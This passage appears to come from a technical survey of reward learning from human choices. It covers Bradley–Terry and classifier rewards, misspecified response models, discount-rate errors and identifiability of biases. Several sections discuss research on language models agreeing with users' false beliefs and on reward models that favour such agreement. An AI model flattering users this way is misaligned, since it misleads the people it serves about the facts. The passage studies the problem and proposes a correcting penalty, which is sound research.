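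As an alternative to Bradley–Terry, Sun and colleagues label each answer as a winner or a loser and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the answer alone. They use the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and each is compared equally often with the other two. With β = 1, they win 81, 50 and 19 percent of their comparisons, so their log-odds are 1.4, 0 and −1.4. The order is right, but the gaps between neighboring answers are 1.4 instead of 1.

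This depends on pairing answers at random. An answer worth 1 that is always compared with an answer worth 0 wins 73 percent of the time, while an answer worth 2 that is always compared with one worth 3 wins 27 percent. A classifier would tend to rank the answer worth 1 above the answer worth 2.

The researchers compared the methods on answers from six language models to prompts from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models served as the true reward and supplied the labels, with error rates between 5 and 38 percent. The researchers then used each learned reward to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, which did best only when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

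These simulated labels followed the logistic rule, so Bradley–Terry was the correct response model, yet it often performed worse. So a correct response model is not always best for ranking answers. But the experiment did not test what happens when people depart from the logistic rule, and it selected the best of 500 answers, which depends only on the order of the rewards.

Comparing answers to different prompts also improved the results, especially when the answers to any one prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons tend to have larger reward gaps and so fewer labelling errors. This helps the reward model rank answers, but not necessarily learn how far apart their rewards are, since people's choices hardly vary when the gap is large. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend, on theoretical grounds, comparing answers with fairly close rewards. The simulated judges also scored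 every prompt on one scale, which people may not be able to do.

### When the size matters too

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies language models' tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs. An example adapted from the paper shows why getting the order of rewards right may not be enough. Half of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake and have a reward of 1. The other half correct it. Nine in ten of the corrections are clumsy and have a reward of 0, and the rest are excellent. The table shows how often the user receives an agreeing answer for different rewards of an excellent correction.

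| Use of the reward | Excellent correction worth 5 | Excellent correction worth 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of four answers | 77% | 77% |
| Train the model, with drift penalty λ = 1 | 15% | 67% |

Both columns rank the answers identically, so picking the best of four gives the same result. Training with the drift penalty weights each answer by exp(reward/λ), which is 2.7 for an agreeing answer. Corrections get an average weight of 15.7 if the excellent ones have a reward of 5, but only 1.3 if they have a reward of 1.5. A response model that preserves the order but shrinks large gaps could therefore make training increase sycophancy when it would otherwise have reduced it.

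In tasks with several steps, the size of the rewards matters even without a drift penalty. Suppose one route earns a single reward of 3 and another earns two rewards of 2. The second route is better, by 4 to 3. Squaring every reward preserves the order of the individual rewards but makes the first route better, by 9 to 8.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function are safe in such tasks. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a person's behaviour, usually demonstrations.) Two reward functions rank all policies in the same way only if one can turn into the other through some combination of these changes:

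- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward
- potential shaping, which pays the agent for entering a state and charges it the same amount, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves

Squaring is not on the list, so a learned reward that only gets the order of individual steps right offers no guarantee about behaviour.

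### How far a small modelling error can spread

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct response model always leads to a nearly correct reward when the reward is learned from demonstrations. They measured the response model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the choices the person makes. This is zero if the model is exact.

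In the worst case, a small error in the response model can cause a large error in the learned reward. In one example, a person chooses a number a between 0 and 1, with reward a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ). If the unknown θ is near 0, low numbers are best, and if it is near 1, high numbers are best. The system assumes the person is noisily rational. The real person is too, except that when θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more drawn to a tiny band of numbers next to 1. If the person picks 1, the system infers that θ is close to 1, when it may really be close to 0.

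The response model is nevertheless almost right. If the band covers a trillionth of the range, the person lands in it about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence is only about 0.01. Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions and any set of observed actions, some hypothetical person would mislead the system this badly. But that person's quirk has to coincide exactly with the observed actions, which the person would rarely take. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice.

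#### A bound on the damage

Their positive result covers better-behaved response models. If θ* is the true reward parameter and θ is the inferred one, then

expected squared error (θ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of a choice's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. For the logistic rule with β = 1, this rate is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the choice. The rate becomes very small when the reward gap is large.

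Suppose people have β = 0.8 but the system assumes β = 1. The table applies the bound to a single pair whose true gap is the largest the system considers possible.

| True gap | Picks the better option | Assumed model predicts | Divergence | Squared error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.2% | 88.1% | 0.010 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 99.83% | 99.97% | 0.001 | 2.56 | 7.9 |

In the second row, the response model is closer to the truth, but the error in the reward is sixteen times as large. A small divergence therefore suggests a small reward error only if the choices are not too one-sided.

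Some reasonable response models lack this guarantee. The rule with 10 percent random answers fails the condition because a label has less and less influence once it contradicts a gap of more than about 1.5. This same property protects the system from mistaken labels. Hong and colleagues give another exception from a small grid, where moving up is best if the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between.

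Their experiments support the optimistic view. In three grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, they simulated people who misjudged how the world worked, were short-sighted, or were still learning. The error in the learned reward shrank as the response model approached the person's real behaviour, and small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward. The same happened with a policy that imitated ten real players of the landing game.

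The test was fairly easy, however, because each task had only one unknown number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. With the human data, the researchers improved the response model by gradually mixing in more of the imitated behaviour. A real improvement might correct one bias but leave another, and the experiment does not show that such a partial correction would always help.

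### Which mismatches are harmless

The large errors in the last table come from multiplying every reward by 0.8, which does not change which policy is best. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) criticises Hong and colleagues' use of squared error because it can be large when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour and tiny when they are opposites, such as when their reward gaps between the same two options are 0.01 and −0.01. The paper instead uses a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same way.

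Using this distance, they give an exact criterion for when a mismatch with the noisy-rational model is harmless. The person must always behave as the model would predict for some other reward that ranks policies the same way as the true one. A wrong β meets this criterion because it changes only the scale of the learned reward.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β can do serious harm. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result, which assumes unlimited data and lets the reward take any scale. Ghosal and colleagues' system had five answers at a time and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards, so a change of scale could not fully compensate for the wrong β. A single change of scale also cannot correct several kinds of feedback that each have a different β.

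#### Slightly wrong discount rates

A slightly wrong discount rate fails the test. Suppose future rewards lose 1 percent of their value per step (a discount factor of 0.99), but the system assumes 2 percent (0.98). The system could then include a term in its learned reward that adds 980 for entering a certain room, subtracts 20 for each further step inside, and subtracts 1,000 for leaving. Under the assumed discount factor, entering and leaving on the next step totals 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, and longer visits also total 0. The term therefore doesn't change the behaviour the system predicts, so no demonstration can rule it out.

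With the correct discount factor, the same visit is worth 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10. If ordinary rewards are around 1, an agent that uses the learned reward with the correct discount factor will give up a lot of ordinary reward to avoid the room. Skalse and Abate prove that errors of this kind are possible however small the mistake in the discount factor. The same is true of mistakes about how actions affect the environment.

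They also prove that, for any continuous response model, nearly correct predictions don't guarantee an accurate reward. For example, if A's reward is 0.01 higher than B's, people pick A 50.25 percent of the time at β = 1, so a bias of half a percentage point towards B is enough to reverse the inferred order. When a person's answers are very noisy, even an important preference may produce a difference this small in their choices.

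Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a small error in the discount factor causes at most a proportionally small divergence. But the bound is very loose. In their grid worlds, which have five actions and rewards of up to 3, confusing discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97 gives a bound of 500, which is too high to be useful.

The larger difference between the two lines of work is in their assumptions about the reward. Hong and colleagues assume one reward fits the data best, and their tasks have a single unknown number. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including one that strangely rewards entering a room. A robot that learns three weights is closer to Hong and colleagues' case, and a neural network is closer to Skalse and Abate's, although training may favour simpler rewards. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results,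 provided the true reward is still allowed.

The discount results also matter much less for chatbots, because when people compare two finished answers, the response model usually includes neither a discount factor nor a model of the environment. Small biases are still a problem.

### When no reward fits the preferences

Shapira and colleagues give an example in which preferences seem to favor one kind of answer but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward favors the other. A model can give four answers to a user with a false belief. A and B agree with the user, and C and D correct the mistake. The model gives these answers 10, 50, 30 and 10 percent of the time. The next table covers the comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one.

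| Pair | Share of these comparisons | People pick the agreeing answer | Log-odds | Fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 39.7% |
| A against D | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50.2% |
| B against C | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 47.0% |
| B against D | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 | 57.6% |
| Weighted average | | 48.4% | 0.32 | 48.4% |

If Bradley–Terry held, each log-odds value would be a reward gap, and their average of 0.32 would mean agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. But the best-fitting rewards for A, B, C and D are −0.27, 0.02, 0.15 and −0.28. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, the average fitted reward is 0.07 lower for agreeing answers than for correcting ones.

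The reversal is possible because the preferences contain a cycle. People pick B over D 98 percent of the time, D over C 94 percent and C over B 64 percent. No set of rewards can match all of these choices, and the fitted rewards badly underestimate how often people pick B over D.

Bradley–Terry gets the majority's preference right in this example. Agreeing answers lose three of the four match-ups and 51.6 percent of the comparisons. Their average log-odds is positive only because one lopsided pair outweighs the other three. Bradley–Terry matches the total number of wins, so it also predicts a 48.4 percent win rate for the whole group. When all the fitted rewards are close together, the gap between two groups is roughly four times the win rate's distance from one half, and 4 × (0.484 − 0.5) is about −0.07. With preferences like these, the "true direction" depends on whether we average choices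 or log-odds.

#### Rewards that favour agreement

The researchers also tested whether public reward models favour agreement. They gave each model 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to questions in which the user suggested something false. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of candidates increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the others.

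If raters want accurate answers but tend to favour agreeable ones, a response model that doesn't account for this bias will treat it as part of the reward. The measurements show that a learned reward's bias towards agreeable answers predicts how behaviour will change when developers select for high reward. They do not prove that raters caused the bias, since a reward model may also fail to recognise which answer is correct.

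### How a known bias can help

A bias does less harm if the response model describes it correctly, and the bias can even make a person's choices more informative. Suppose someone can have a biscuit now, worth 1, or a meal after three steps, worth an unknown amount m. A perfect planner takes the meal whenever m is above 1, so a system can't tell from that choice whether the meal is worth 2 or 20. A short-sighted person who halves the value of a reward for every step of delay takes the meal only if m is above 8. A system that knows about this bias can tell from the person's choice whether m is above 8.

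Suppose the meal is worth 5 and the short-sighted person takes the biscuit. The table shows what the system infers under three response models.

| Assumed model | Conclusion from taking the biscuit |
|---|---|
| Perfect planner | m is below 1 |
| Value falls by 40 percent per step | m is below 4.6 |
| Value halves per step (correct) | m is below 8 |

Assuming perfect planning leads to the absurd conclusion that the meal is worth less than the biscuit. The middle model includes the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, and the resulting estimate is only slightly wrong.

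In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan found a similar pattern in simulations. On randomly generated tasks, wrongly assuming noisy-rational choice made reward inference much worse. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than the noisy-rational one. In a driving task, assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness still worked better than assuming none. Hong and colleagues cite this work as showing that reward inference can be better with an irrational person than with an optimal expert, if the person's type of irrationality is known.

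People who are still learning can also reveal more than people who already choose perfectly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of learner. One is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always choosing the best option, falls towards zero. An observer can find out which option is best by predicting that this learner will repeat its last choice. But no method can guarantee recovery of the other options' rewards, because the learner may stop trying them.

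The second kind of learner makes noisy-rational choices based on estimates that gradually become accurate. It continues to choose every option occasionally, and how often it chooses each one reveals their relative rewards. The researchers prove that an observer can recover these rewards by counting choices, if the observer knows β and the sum of all the rewards. Someone who explores films at random out of curiosity would not fit this model, and the observer could wrongly infer that they prefer the films they chose.

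### Learning the bias together with the reward

A correct model of a bias is useful, but learning the bias and the reward from the same data is hard because different combinations of the two can predict exactly the same behaviour. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 88 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Reward gap, tea minus coffee | Response model |
|---|---|---|
| Likes tea and usually chooses well | 2 | β = 1 |
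| Likes coffee and usually chooses badly | −2 | β = −1 |
| Has no preference but a habit of picking tea | 0 | constant pull of 2 towards tea |

All three explanations give this choice the same probability, so seeing the person repeat it would not distinguish them. Watching the person choose among other drinks would not rule out the second explanation either, because flipping the signs of both β and every reward leaves every prediction unchanged.

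Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring the simplest explanation of behaviour is not enough to identify the right reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) summarises the result as showing that a preference for joint simplicity of the reward and the response model always leaves degenerate solutions, which fit the behaviour but get the goals wrong.

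Choosing the simplest combination of reward and response model that reproduces a person's behaviour can lead away from the truth. Any such combination is itself a description of the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest possible description. The theory that people want exactly what they do, and do it perfectly, is barely longer than that. A true account of someone's goals and weaknesses will probably be longer.

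In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations on many similar tasks, estimating the response model and the reward in separate steps. If a person has the same bias in every task but different goals, the tasks together restrict what the bias can be. Shah and colleagues had only partial success and, according to Hong and colleagues, concluded that the approach is difficult without prior knowledge.

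#### What can separate the two

The impossibility result applies when behaviour is the only evidence and simplicity the only assumption. Other evidence or stronger assumptions can avoid it. For example, most reward-learning systems assume that β is positive, meaning that people don't systematically prefer the worse option. That assumption rules out the second explanation of the tea drinker but not the third.

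It also helps to know when a person's choices are trustworthy. Suppose someone picks crisps over fruit 27 percent of the time when planning meals in the morning, and 88 percent of the time in the evening. The log-odds of picking crisps are about −1 in the morning and 2 in the evening. If the morning choices are free of temptation, fruit is better by 1 and temptation adds 3 to the log-odds in the evening. If the evening choices reflect what the person wants, crisps are better by 2 and something shifts the morning log-odds by 3 towards fruit. Both accounts fit the data equally well, so someone has to decide which choices to trust.

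A person's choices in a task with a known reward, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase, are firmer evidence about the response model because the reward does not have to be inferred from them too. Using that model to infer people's own goals requires assuming that they make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue those goals.

Questions with verifiable answers can play a similar role for language models. If a user's belief is false, developers know that a preference for an answer that agrees with the user is not a preference for accuracy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers on such prompts, and calculate the smallest penalty that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic. In the earlier example with excellent corrections worth 1.5, a penalty of 0.70 keeps the share of agreeing answers at 50 percent, whereas without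 it the share would rise to 67 percent. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement. It also doesn't remove the original model's sycophancy, or directly address questions where nobody knows whether the user is right.
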